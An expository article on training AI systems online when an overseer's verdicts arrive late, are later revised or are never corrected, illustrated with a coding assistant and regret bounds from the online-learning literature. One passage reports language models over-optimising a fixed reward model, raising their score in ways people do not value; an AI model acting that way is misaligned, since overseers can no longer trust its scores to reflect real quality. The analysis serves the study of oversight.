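# Delayed and revised overseer judgments in online training

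## How online training uses an overseer's judgments

Online training means training an AI system while people are using it. The system acts, an overseer judges the action, training software updates the system based on the judgment, and the system acts again. More often, developers train a model on data they gathered beforehand, and the model does not learn from the work it does after release.

The overseer is the person, model, or fixed procedure (such as a suite of software tests) that supplies the judgments. A verdict is its judgment of one action. The simplest theory assumes that every verdict arrives immediately and is correct. In practice, a user may not find out until a month later that a piece of advice was bad, or a specialist may overrule a hurried first reviewer. By then the system has made many more decisions and may already have trained on the first verdict. This raises the questions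 of how much the delay harms learning and whether a later correction undoes the effect of training on the wrong verdict.

### The loop

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes the loop as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner picks an option, incurs a loss that measures how bad the pick was, and then receives some feedback about that loss. The learner incurs the loss whether or not it finds out about it, just as faulty code does harm whether or not anyone has noticed the fault. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) even allows for a learner that never sees its own reward.

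Below, a loss is 0 for a good action and 1 for a bad one unless stated otherwise. Raw feedback seldom comes in this form. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists the signals researchers have collected from chatbot users: thumbs up or down, written comments, the length of a user's reply, and the tone of the next message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that real environments mostly return text, such as an error message, and rarely a number.

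An overseer's judgments often reach the system through a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgments to score the first one's outputs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), researchers alternated between updating the reward model and updating the language model, and the versions they tried without a reward model did clearly worse. In such a set-up, a mistaken verdict affects the reward model and, through it, the language model. The software in *CLaaS* (2026) stores records of the system's live work in a buffer, trains on them in the background, and loads the new weights into the running model. So even if the overseer judges instantly, the system can make more decisions before a verdict affects it.

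The running example is a coding assistant that makes T = 10,000 suggestions. For each, it either patches the existing code or rewrites it, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the result. Some accepted suggestions turn out to be faulty weeks later. If developers request 50 suggestions per working day, the run takes 200 working days, and a four-week wait to discover a fault spans 1,000 suggestions. The delay, d, is the number of suggestions made during that wait.

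The example's numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser, a program that inspects code without executing it, on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by coding agents. It found that passing review and being merged was not a reliable sign of quality. Most of the new problems were "code smells", meaning awkward structure that makes later changes harder. Bugs were rarer but often severe. An analyser's warning is not a failure in use, so the study does not measure how often accepted code fails. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) is closer to the example's timescale. It followed 26,283 merged pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) for 90 days and counted later rewrites and reversals.

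### Regret

The standard measure of a learner's performance is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that was best in hindsight. We can use regret to measure how much a delay hurts performance.

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minᵤ Σ ℓₜ(u), with both sums over t = 1, …, T

Here xₜ is the option the learner took in round t, ℓₜ gives the loss of each option in that round, and u is any option held fixed in every round. If the assistant makes 900 faulty suggestions, and it would have made 820 by patching every time, its regret is 80.

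The definition applies however the losses are generated. They may follow a fixed probability distribution (the stochastic case) or form any sequence, including one an opponent designed to do the most harm (the adversarial case). The adversarial assumption is safer for a codebase that changes as the assistant edits it.

How regret grows with the number of decisions, T, shows whether a learner is learning. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and about 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision. The average gap to the best fixed option shrinks towards zero, and Orabona calls such a learner "no-regret". If regret grows in proportion to T, say as 0.05T, the learner keeps making five more errors per hundred decisions than the best fixed option.

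A learner with low regret can still do a great deal of damage when every option is bad, because regret only compares it with the best of them. The guarantee also assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so no single decision can count for much. This resembles the low-stakes setting, where any small number of decisions can do only a little harm. According to Orabona's historical notes, the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the idea in 1951, disliked the word "regret", partly because it might suggest "that the loss necessarily becomes known". His objection is relevant when verdicts arrive late.

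### Full-information and bandit feedback

Learners also differ in whether a verdict covers only the option they chose or others as well. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives everyday examples. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, which is full-information feedback. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns only whether the visitor clicked on it, which is bandit feedback. The term comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays. In an intermediate case, a shop that sells a song at one price knows the customer would also have bought it at any lower price.

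Bandit feedback forces the learner to explore. If the assistant always patches, it never finds out whether rewriting would have been better, so it must sometimes choose the option that looks worse. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the learner is compared with the best fixed action in hindsight under both full and bandit feedback, although the bandit learner sees much less of the information it needs to find that action.

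A common method fills in the missing losses with estimates. If the assistant patches with probability 0.2 and the patch turns out bad, with a loss of 1, the learner records a loss of 1/0.2 = 5 for patching and 0 for the option it did not take. Over many such cases, the learner records 5 for patching one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the recorded loss is correct on average. Individual estimates are much noisier than observed losses, however, and the learner must store the probability with which it acted so that it can calculate the estimate when a late judgment arrives.

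The coding assistant gets bandit feedback when a human reviews the one suggestion it made. It would get full information if it drafted both a patch and a rewrite each time and ran the same tests on both. Its long-run feedback is even more limited, because rejected code never runs, so no later failure or success can show whether the reviewer was right to reject it. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a similar case, a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox.

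### Following the leader, with a brake

The obvious way for a learner to use the verdicts it has is to pick whatever would have done best so far, which researchers call following the leader. This can work very well. In an example from Orabona, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, whatever the numbers are. The method succeeds here because one more number barely changes an average over many rounds.

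The method fails where the leader, the best choice so far, can change abruptly. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a small example. The learner picks x between −1 and 1. The first loss is x/2, and after that the losses alternate between −x and x. The running total therefore alternates between x/2 and −x/2, and the leader alternates between −1 and 1. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while a learner that stayed at 0 would have lost nothing, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

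Follow-the-regularised-leader adds a penalty that stops the jumping. In round t the learner takes

xₜ = the x that minimises ψ(x) + ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓₜ₋₁(x)

where ψ, the regulariser, is a function that favours some default choice and makes large moves away from it expensive. The method can run with a ψ that changes over time, but a fixed one is enough here.

When the learner chooses probabilities over a list of N options, the sum of past losses reduces to one number per option: L(i), the total loss of option i so far. These running sums are the learner's whole state. Take as regulariser (1/η) Σ p(i) ln p(i), which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and the minimum has a simple form:

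p(i) is proportional to exp(−η L(i))

The exponential weights rule chooses the probabilities p(i) that minimise the expected loss Σ p(i) L(i) plus the regulariser (1/η) Σ p(i) ln p(i). At the minimum, the derivatives are equal across options, so L(i) + (1/η) ln p(i) is the same number for every i. Solving for p(i) gives p(i) ∝ exp(−η L(i)). *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) states the same equivalence between the rule and the minimisation. The learning rate η sets how strongly each loss counts.

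In a three-round example of the coding assistant with full information, η = ln 2, so each loss of 1 halves an option's weight.

| Round | Probability of patch, rewrite | Loss of patch, rewrite | Expected loss | Running sums afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | 1, 2 |

The assistant's expected loss is 1.63. Patching every time would have given a loss of 1, so the regret is 0.63. In round 4 the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, as in round 2, because they depend only on the total losses so far, and patching's total is again lower by 1.

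A learning rate of ln 2 suits a demonstration but not a long run. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona's choice of η = √(2 ln N / T) guarantees an expected regret of at most √(2T ln N). With two options and 10,000 suggestions, η is about 0.012 and the bound is about 118. A thousand options would raise the bound only to about 372. With η at 0.012, one bad mark lowers an option's probability from 50% to 49.7%, while a hundred extra bad marks against the same option lower it to about 24%. So an occasional error by the overseer has little effect, but repeated errors in one direction have a large effect even if they affect only one suggestion in a hundred.

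Running sums are also useful because they give every loss the same weight, whatever order the losses arrive in. Orabona contrasts this with online mirror descent, a related family of methods that stores only the learner's current position. If an update would move that position outside the permitted range, the method pulls it back to the edge and loses the information in the overshoot. A neural network is even less like a record of past losses, because its weights contain no separate entry for each verdict.

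### Late, revised, or never revised

An overseer's verdict can be late, wrong and later revised, or wrong and never revised. If a reviewer approves a faulty rewrite, any of these three cases can result, depending on what the developers do with the approval.

They might ignore the approval and wait four weeks to see whether the code fails. Every verdict in the sums is then final, and correct as far as anyone can tell, but the sums always lack the latest 1,000 entries. Joulani and colleagues model this by labelling each piece of feedback with the number of its round, since verdicts may arrive in batches or out of order. Their motivating case is an advertising system that must keep choosing advertisements for new visitors while it waits to learn whether earlier visitors clicked. They show that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones.

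The developers might instead train on the approval at once. The provisional verdict gives the rewrite a loss of 0, and after the failure four weeks later, the final verdict changes the loss to 1. The running sum for rewriting was too low by 1 for the 1,000 suggestions in between. Adding 1 corrects the sum but does not change the suggestions users have already received.

Alternatively, nobody may connect the failure with the suggestion, and the recorded loss stays at 0. More data does not correct errors of this sort. Suppose 10% of patches and 20% of rewrites are faulty, and review catches every faulty patch but only a quarter of faulty rewrites. The recorded loss rates are then 10% for patching and 5% for rewriting. Exponential weights will shift towards rewriting, which is the right response to the recorded rates, but over 10,000 suggestions the assistant will produce up to 1,000 more faults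 than if it had always patched. Regret measured by the true losses grows in proportion to T, and the bound of 118 holds only for regret measured by the recorded losses.

Something similar happens when developers train a language model against a fixed reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarises research showing that the language model at first improves in the judgment of the people whose preferences the reward model imitates, but eventually over-optimises, continuing to raise its score in ways those people do not value.

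Nobody seems to have measured directly how often verdicts on code go unrevised, but there are reasons to expect that it happens often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests from coding agents had no record of human review, which leaves the decision whether to merge as the only early verdict on them. It also cites work in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, it was more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs.

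Tracing a correction back to its cause is also hard. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), researchers at one company checked whether the developer behind a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled requests, against a base rate of 45.5%. But pull requests for new features by the same developers rose nearly as much, and the estimated difference between the two effects, 0.3 points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had no record of which files each change touched, so they could not match fixes to the changes they repaired, and they call the result only suggestive. A training system with the same records could detect that something had gone wrong but could not identify which verdict to replace.

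## When the verdict arrives late: the cost in regret

In the simplest case of delay, the developers train the assistant only on final verdicts. Each verdict is then correct but arrives d decisions late, and any extra regret comes from choices the assistant would have made differently had it known the missing verdicts.

### Running copies in rotation

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, found the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret for full-information feedback with a fixed, known delay of d rounds. The strategy runs d + 1 separate copies of a learner designed for immediate verdicts, using them in rotation.

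With d = 2 there are three copies. Copy A handles suggestions 1, 4, 7 and so on, copy B handles 2, 5, 8, and copy C handles 3, 6, 9. The verdict on suggestion 1 arrives after suggestions 2 and 3, just before copy A makes suggestion 4. Each copy receives the verdict on its last suggestion before making its next one, so the guarantee for immediate verdicts applies to each copy.

To get the total regret, let f(T) be the learner's regret bound over T decisions without delay. Each copy makes T/(d + 1) decisions, and its regret against the option that was best on those decisions is at most f(T/(d + 1)). An option held fixed for the whole run cannot beat a comparison that gives each copy its own best option, so the total regret is at most the sum over copies:

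Regret(T) ≤ (d + 1) · f(T/(d + 1))

If f(T) = c√T for some constant c, the right-hand side is c(d + 1)√(T/(d + 1)) = c√((d + 1)T), which is √(d + 1) times the bound without delay.

Without the constant, the regret bound for 10,000 suggestions is about 100 with no delay and about 1,005 with a delay of 100. With the constant for two options from Orabona's bound, these become 118 and 1,183. Ignoring the constant again, the bound on average regret per decision is √((d + 1)/T), the same as for a learner with immediate verdicts after T/(d + 1) decisions. An assistant that has made 10,000 suggestions with a delay of 100 therefore has the same guarantee on average regret as one that has made 99 with no delay.

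When the delay is close to T, the bound is about T, which rules nothing out because each loss lies between 0 and 1 and regret can never exceed T. The bound stops being useful at a somewhat shorter delay. An assistant that ignores every verdict and tosses a fair coin between patching and rewriting has an expected regret of at most T/2, or 5,000, because its expected loss is the average of the two options' totals. The rotation bound, with its constant, reaches 5,000 at a delay of about 1,800 suggestions. At the four-week delay of 1,000 suggestions, it is about 3,725, only modestly below the coin toss's limit of 5,000.

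Rotation also becomes awkward at long delays. Joulani and colleagues extended it to varying delays by giving each new decision to any copy that is not waiting for a verdict and creating another copy if all of them are waiting. This requires one more copy than the largest number of outstanding verdicts. For the coding assistant with a four-week delay, that is 1,001 copies, each making about ten suggestions in the whole run. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, point out that each copy learns from only part of the observed data and that the copies never share what they learn.

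They show that one copy of exponential weights can do the job instead. It adds each loss to the running sums when the loss arrives. With N options and losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most

(ln N)/η + η(T/8 + D/4)

where D is the sum of the delays of all T verdicts. With a constant delay, D is about dT, and the best choice of the learning rate η gives a bound of order √((d + 1)T), the same order as rotation.

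### Why no learner can do much better

With full-information feedback, no learner can avoid the factor of √(d + 1). One way to show this is to split the T decisions into blocks of d + 1 and toss a fair coin for each block. On heads, every patch in the block has a loss of 1 and every rewrite a loss of 0, and on tails the losses are reversed. Joulani and colleagues sketch this kind of construction, in which the losses change only once every d + 1 rounds.

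The verdict on the first suggestion in a block arrives after d further suggestions, when the block is over. The learner therefore has no information about a block's coin during that block, and earlier coins do not help predict it. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is 1/2 per suggestion, or T/2 in total.

The best fixed option in hindsight does better than T/2, because the coin seldom splits the blocks exactly in half. There are m = T/(d + 1) blocks, and the number of heads in m tosses differs from m/2 by about 0.4√m on average. One of the two options is therefore bad in only about m/2 − 0.4√m blocks. Each block contains d + 1 decisions, so the learner's expected regret is about

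0.4 (d + 1) √(T/(d + 1)) = 0.4 √((d + 1)T)

This has the same order as the rotation bound. The constant 0.4 comes from the calculation above, not the paper. With 10,000 suggestions and a delay of 100, there are 99 blocks, and no learner can guarantee expected regret below about 400. The same argument without delay gives 40.

The construction increases regret because the losses change about as often as the verdicts arrive. Each verdict is correct, but it reaches the learner after the block it describes has ended, and it has no bearing on the next block.

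### When the losses are random

Suppose instead that 10% of patches and 20% of rewrites are faulty throughout the run, and that each suggestion's outcome is independent of the others. A verdict on a suggestion from four weeks ago is then as useful for predicting the next outcome as a verdict on one from this morning. The delay only leaves the learner d verdicts short, which is why it adds to regret in the stochastic case rather than multiplying it.

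Joulani and colleagues prove this with a method that runs an ordinary learner, designed for immediate verdicts, inside a system that keeps a separate store of unused verdicts for each option. When the inner learner picks patching, the system checks the store for patches. If the store holds a verdict, the system passes it on at once, and the inner learner makes its next choice without anything being suggested to a real user. If the store is empty, the system keeps suggesting patches to real users until a verdict on some patch arrives. The order of the verdicts on an option does not matter, because each one is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the inner learner behaves exactly as it would without delay.

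Delay adds regret only through the surplus suggestions that the system makes while a store is empty. For each option, the surplus is at most the largest number of verdicts outstanding on that option at any one time. Each surplus suggestion adds Δ to the regret on average, where Δ is the difference between that option's loss rate and the best option's. In the example, Δ is 0.1 for rewriting and 0 for patching, so a delay of 100 adds at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 faults on average.

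| Delay d | Adversarial losses: √((d + 1)T) for T = 10,000 | Random losses: faults added by the delay, at most 0.1 × d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 332 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,005 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3,164 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column is added to the regret the learner would have had anyway, which can be much larger. Joulani and colleagues also adapt UCB1, a standard bandit method that picks the option whose results could plausibly turn out best given the verdicts so far, to handle delay. For this example, their bound is about 737 faults without delay and 747 with a delay of 100.

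The proof assumes that the length of each delay is independent of the outcome. Software faults often violate this assumption. A crash may appear within a day, while a reviewer can call a suggestion sound only after four weeks without a fault. The store would then contain only failures for the first month, and an option whose faults appear quickly would look worse than an equally faulty one whose faults appear slowly.

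A real codebase probably lies between the two cases. If the relative merits of patching and rewriting stay the same for months, the right-hand column is the better guide. If they change every few weeks, the losses look more like the blocks in the lower bound.

### One learner for bandit feedback

Rotation also works with bandit feedback, but inefficiently, because each of the d + 1 copies must explore all K options for itself (K is the N in the formulas above). The bound becomes √((d + 1)KT). In 2013 Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this bound could be improved. The block argument does not settle the question for bandits, because a learner can try several options within one block and learn about all of them once the verdicts arrive.

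Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that the best possible regret against adversarial losses is of order √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. A single learner achieves this by running Exp3, which applies exponential weights to losses estimated from bandit feedback. The learner updates as soon as each verdict arrives and bases each decision on the verdicts received so far.

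The K and the d add up because they enter the proof as separate costs. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, give a version of the bound that shows them. With a constant delay and a small enough learning rate, the regret is at most

(ln K)/η + η(e/2)KT + ηdT

where e is about 2.718. The first term is the cost of starting with no knowledge of the options, and it shrinks as the learning rate grows. The second comes from noise in the estimated losses, which is worse with more options because the learner sees each option less often. The third comes from drift. Each verdict moves the probabilities by about η on average, so the d outstanding verdicts would move them by about ηd, and the learner pays at most about that much extra per decision.

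With 50 options, 10,000 decisions and a delay of 100, rotation has a regret bound of √(101 × 50 × 10,000), or about 7,100, while the single learner's is √(150 × 10,000), or about 1,225. Without delay, the bound would be about 707. With 1,000 options, the same delay raises the single learner's bound only from 3,162 to 3,317. A bandit learner with many options needs so many decisions to try them all that a delay much smaller than the number of options makes little difference. The coding assistant has only two options, so nearly all of its bound comes from the delay.

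### Uneven delays and skipping

Real delays differ from one verdict to the next. For adversarial losses the quantity that matters is the total delay D, the sum of the delays over all T decisions. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give the best possible worst-case regret as

√(KT) + √D

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With a constant delay D is dT, and the formula agrees with √((K + d)T) to within a small constant. If half the verdicts take 10 suggestions and the other half take 190, D is still about 1,000,000, the same as when every verdict takes 100, and so is the bound.

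Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, prove that D also equals the number of verdicts the learner is still waiting for at each decision, summed over all decisions. None of these bounds limits how many cases the overseer can have under review at once.

A few extremely late verdicts can make a regret bound much worse than it needs to be. The basic method of Thune and colleagues keeps the learning rate below 1/(4e × the longest delay). If one verdict out of 10,000 arrives at the very end of the run, the learning rate must stay below about 0.00001, whereas a rate of about 0.005 would suit two options without delay. The learner would hardly learn anything, and its regret bound would exceed the number of rounds.

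Their remedy, called Skipper, ignores any verdict that takes longer than a set threshold. Each ignored verdict adds at most 1 to the regret, because the loss in a round lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the verdicts on the first 100 suggestions take about 10,000 rounds each and all the others arrive at once. Then D is about 1,000,000, as if every verdict were 100 rounds late, and √D is about 1,000. Ignoring those 100 verdicts adds at most 100 to the regret and leaves the rest of the run with no delay. With two options, the total falls from about 1,140 to about 240. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) gives a similar example in which skipping improves the bound's dependence on the number of rounds from T^(3/4) to T^(1/2).

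As a rule of thumb, it is better to ignore a verdict if its delay is longer than about 2√D, which is 2,000 rounds when D is 1,000,000. This follows from the formula, though the papers do not state it in this form. Keeping a verdict with delay m raises √D by about m/(2√D), whereas ignoring it adds at most 1 to the regret.

Thune and colleagues can set the threshold without knowing D beforehand only if they know each verdict's delay when they act. They give the example of a laboratory that can quote its backlog when it accepts a sample, but nobody can say in advance how long a software fault will stay hidden. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, two later papers removed this requirement.

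Thune and colleagues' analysis also assumes that a round's delay does not depend on which option the learner takes, which is a serious assumption for the coding assistant. Under it, a skipped round is missing from every option's record alike. Suppose instead that verdicts on rewrites always take longer than the threshold and verdicts on patches never do. The learner would add losses to the running sum for patching and none to the sum for rewriting, so rewriting would look faultless and the learner would shift towards it. The number of skipped rounds would then grow in proportion to T, and so might the regret, as when nobody ever corrects a wrong approval.

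### Harm with no record of its cause

So far each verdict has come with a label showing which decision it concerns, but often there is none. Failures in a software product may increase in the fourth week without anyone knowing which of a thousand suggestions caused the increase, and one faulty suggestion may cause several small failures on different days.

In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, which first appeared in shorter form in 2018, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) study a bandit problem where the loss from each decision can be spread in any way over that round and the next d rounds, with a total of at most 1. In each round the learner sees only the sum of the parts of losses that fall in that round. Their example is an advertising campaign that runs on radio, television and the web at once, where the manager sees total sales change but not which channel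 changed them.

Their solution is to take the same option many times in a row. If the assistant patches for 2d + 1 suggestions, the first d rounds may still contain harm from its earlier choices, but all the harm in the remaining d + 1 rounds comes from patches. The total harm in those d + 1 rounds comes from at most 2d + 1 suggestions, so dividing it by 2d + 1 gives a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary bandit learner can treat this number as a single verdict on patching and choose the option for the next block.

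An adversary that knew where each block began could place heavy losses in its first d rounds, which the learner does not use. The method therefore randomises the length of each block, with a minimum of 2d + 1 rounds.

There are about T/(2d + 1) blocks, so an ordinary bandit learner has regret of about √(KT/(2d + 1)) measured in blocks. Multiplying by the block length, 2d + 1, gives √((2d + 1)KT), which is of the same order as the paper's bound, √((d + 1)KT). The paper also proves that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

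For 10,000 suggestions and a delay of 100, the regret bound with two options is about 1,420 when verdicts are unlabelled and about 1,010 when they are labelled. With 50 options, the bounds are about 7,100 and 1,225. Once the delay is much longer than the number of options, K, losing the labels multiplies the bound by about √K.

In practice, a learner can find out little with blocks this long. With a delay of 100, each block lasts at least 201 suggestions, or four working days, and the 200-day run contains at most about 50 blocks. With a four-week delay, each block lasts at least 2,001 suggestions, or eight weeks, and the run contains at most five. The team would in effect be running five long trials, each using only patching or only rewriting.

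The method also requires knowing d. If d is unknown, the best result Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite has regret of order T^(2/3). The method further assumes that harms add up, but two code changes may each be harmless alone and cause a failure together.

If the losses are random, missing labels add much less regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe earlier work by Pike-Burke and colleagues in which each reward arrives at a single random time, mixed with others and without a label. When the learner knows the average delay, its regret is of the same order as with labelled verdicts.

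### Handling either kind of loss

A developer seldom knows in advance whether losses will be random or adversarial. A learner designed for random losses can have regret proportional to T if the losses shift, while one designed for adversarial losses may have extra regret from the delay throughout the run even when the losses are stable. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a single method that comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret in both cases.

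The learner begins by assuming that the losses are random. It chooses equally often among the remaining options and drops any whose record is clearly worse than the rest. It still takes dropped options occasionally, because an adversary could make an option good just after the learner drops it. Meanwhile, it tests whether the losses still look random. One test checks that each option's estimated loss stays within the range that earlier data allow. Another checks that the learner's regret is no larger than random losses would produce. If a test fails, the learner switches to a method designed for adversarial losses.

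With random losses, the delay adds about d times the average of Δ over all the options to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some added regret of this size is unavoidable because no verdict arrives during the first d decisions. The learner can do no better than spread those choices evenly, and each one adds the average Δ. For the coding assistant, that average is 0.05, so a delay of 100 adds about 5 faults. The bound of Joulani and colleagues allowed 10, and with K options it can be K times larger than the new bound.

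The improvement over earlier learners designed for both cases is larger. With a fixed delay d and few options, Schlisselberg and colleagues bound the regret for random losses over T decisions by √T + d, and they note that the previous method's regret could reach √(dT). With 10,000 decisions and a delay of 100, these are about 200 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Continuous choices and curved losses

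Many learners choose from a continuous range rather than a list. A spam filter sets a threshold, for example, and a training algorithm sets a model's weights. For such problems, Ryabchenko and colleagues give a general way to adapt a learner designed for immediate verdicts to late ones. Their method uses a single learner that updates each time a verdict arrives, instead of running several copies.

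The regret can be split into two parts. The first is the ordinary regret of a learner that receives the same losses without delay, in the order they arrive. The second is the drift between the learner's choice in a round and the choice it would make when that round's verdict arrives. To limit drift, the underlying learner is penalized for changing its choices too quickly. The method doesn't require knowing the delays or the length of the run in advance.

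The gain is largest with bandit feedback. One earlier bound had a delay term of order √(T × longest delay), where T is the number of rounds, and the new one has √D, where D is the total delay. If one verdict arrives at the end of a run of 10,000 rounds and the rest arrive immediately, the delay term falls from 10,000 to 100.

Delay has a different effect when the loss function is strongly curved, meaning that it rises at least as steeply as some fixed parabola on either side of its minimum. The squared error in the number-guessing example is strongly curved, which is why the learner there had regret of order ln T rather than √T. If the last d of t numbers are missing when the learner computes its average, the average moves by at most d/t, so the extra loss in round t is at most about 2d/t. Because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T, the extra regret over T rounds is of order d ln T.

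With T = 10,000 and a delay of d = 10, d ln T is about 92 and √(dT) is about 316. With a delay of 100, they are about 921 and 1,000, so curvature gives little advantage. The advantage disappears at a delay of about T/(ln T)², which is 118 here.

*Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) gives a learner that achieves the better of the two rates without knowing which applies. Its regret is of order min{σ ln T, √D} + ln T, where σ is the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once. Earlier bounds used the longest delay in place of σ. If a single verdict arrives at the end of the run, the earlier bound is about 92,000, which is too large to be useful. In the new bound, σ is 1 and the delay term is about 9.

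### When each decision has its own circumstances

Whether a coding assistant should patch or rewrite depends on the file, the language and the request, which together form the context of the decision. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Regret is measured against the best policy, a rule that assigns an option to each context, and the contexts and delays can be adversarial.

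If the learner can list all P policies, the best possible regret is of order √(KT ln P) + √(D ln P). With 1,000 policies, two options (K), 10,000 suggestions (T) and a delay of 100 on each (a total delay D of 1,000,000), the first term is about 370 and the second about 2,630. A larger set of policies therefore increases the regret from delay as well as the regret from learning.

A large model could follow too many policies to list. The usual alternative is to train a predictor of each option's loss in each context and use its predictions to choose. Without delay, this predictor only needs to be accurate on average, round by round. Levy and colleagues prove that this is not enough with delay. They construct a problem with a delay of one round and a predictor that makes no errors when verdicts are immediate, and show that every learner has regret proportional to T on it.

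Accuracy alone is not enough of a guarantee because it only requires the predictor in use at round t to be right about round t. The predictor may change completely between rounds, so even a version one round old may be useless for the present context. Levy and colleagues therefore also require the predictor to be stable. They take the largest change in any of its predictions between consecutive rounds, square it, sum these squares over the run, and require the expected total to be at most β. If verdicts arrive in the order of the decisions, the delay then adds a term of order √(longest delay × D × β) to the regret.

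With a constant delay of 100 and β equal to 1, that term is √(100 × 1,000,000), or 10,000, which is as large as T. The paper's lower bound is smaller by a factor of the square root of the longest delay, so a better learner may exist. The paper proves stability only for predictors that are weighted combinations of a finite list of candidate functions, not for neural networks trained by gradient descent.

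## When a provisional verdict is later replaced

The reviewer's opinion is available the same day and is usually right, so waiting four weeks for every final verdict wastes useful information. If the developers train on the opinion at once, the software must later add the final verdict minus the provisional one to the running sum. For an approved rewrite that turns out to be faulty, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

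### Why a running sum recovers

Past verdicts affect the choices of follow-the-regularised-leader only through the sum of losses. Once the software has revised a verdict, the sum contains

provisional + (final − provisional) = final

which is what it would contain if the final verdict had arrived on the first day. The regulariser ψ has not changed either, so the learner makes the same choice from then on. This holds exactly, for any number of wrong verdicts and in whatever order the corrections arrive.

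Suppose that in the three-round example of exponential weights, with η = ln 2, the reviewer wrongly approves the first rewrite and the correction arrives only after round 3.

| Round | Probability of patch, rewrite | True loss of patch, rewrite | Expected loss | Recorded sums afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, then 1, 2 after the correction |

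In round 4 the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as when every verdict was correct from the start. The expected loss over the three rounds is 1.67 instead of 1.63. The correction does not change rounds 2 and 3, in which the wrong approval had made rewriting more likely. Rewriting was the worse choice in round 2 and happened to be the better one in round 3.

The software must store the provisional verdict on each suggestion until the final verdict arrives, so that it can compute the difference between them. With bandit feedback, it must also store the probability with which the assistant chose the suggestion, and divide the difference by that probability. If the difference is 1 and the stored probability is 0.2, the software should add 5. If it used the assistant's current probability of 0.5 instead, it would add only 2.

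The result is weaker under bandit feedback in one respect. After the correction, the sums match what the same suggestions would have produced with correct verdicts, but a learner given correct verdicts from the start would have made different suggestions and so collected different evidence. The corrected estimates are still right on average.

Learners that store only their current position do not recover in this way. Suppose a spam filter keeps a threshold between 0 and 1, currently 0.8, and a provisional verdict pushes it up by 0.4. The threshold stops at 1. If the final verdict cancels the push, the software subtracts 0.4, which leaves the threshold at 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. A filter that stored the unclipped total of 1.2, and clipped it only when acting, would return to 0.8. A neural network also keeps no running sum, so the argument does not apply to it.

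### What the wrong verdicts cost in the meantime

The remaining loss comes from the suggestions the assistant makes while its sums are wrong. The derivation below does not come from a paper, but Bar-On and Mansour (2024) had already proved a more general bound by the same argument in *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations*. Their framework lets an adversary overwrite any earlier verdict in any round. In their example, an advertisement's recorded value rises when a user clicks, rises again with a purchase, and falls if the user leaves without buying.

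Take full-information feedback, losses between 0 and 1, a constant delay d, and a gap of at most ε between the provisional and the final verdict on each option. Compare the actual learner with an ideal one that has every final verdict at once. Both use exponential weights with the same learning rate η. The actual learner's regret splits into two parts:

Regret(T) = regret of the ideal learner + Σ (actual learner's expected loss − ideal learner's expected loss)

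The ideal learner has no delay, so its regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which is the bound of Korotin and colleagues with the delay set to zero.

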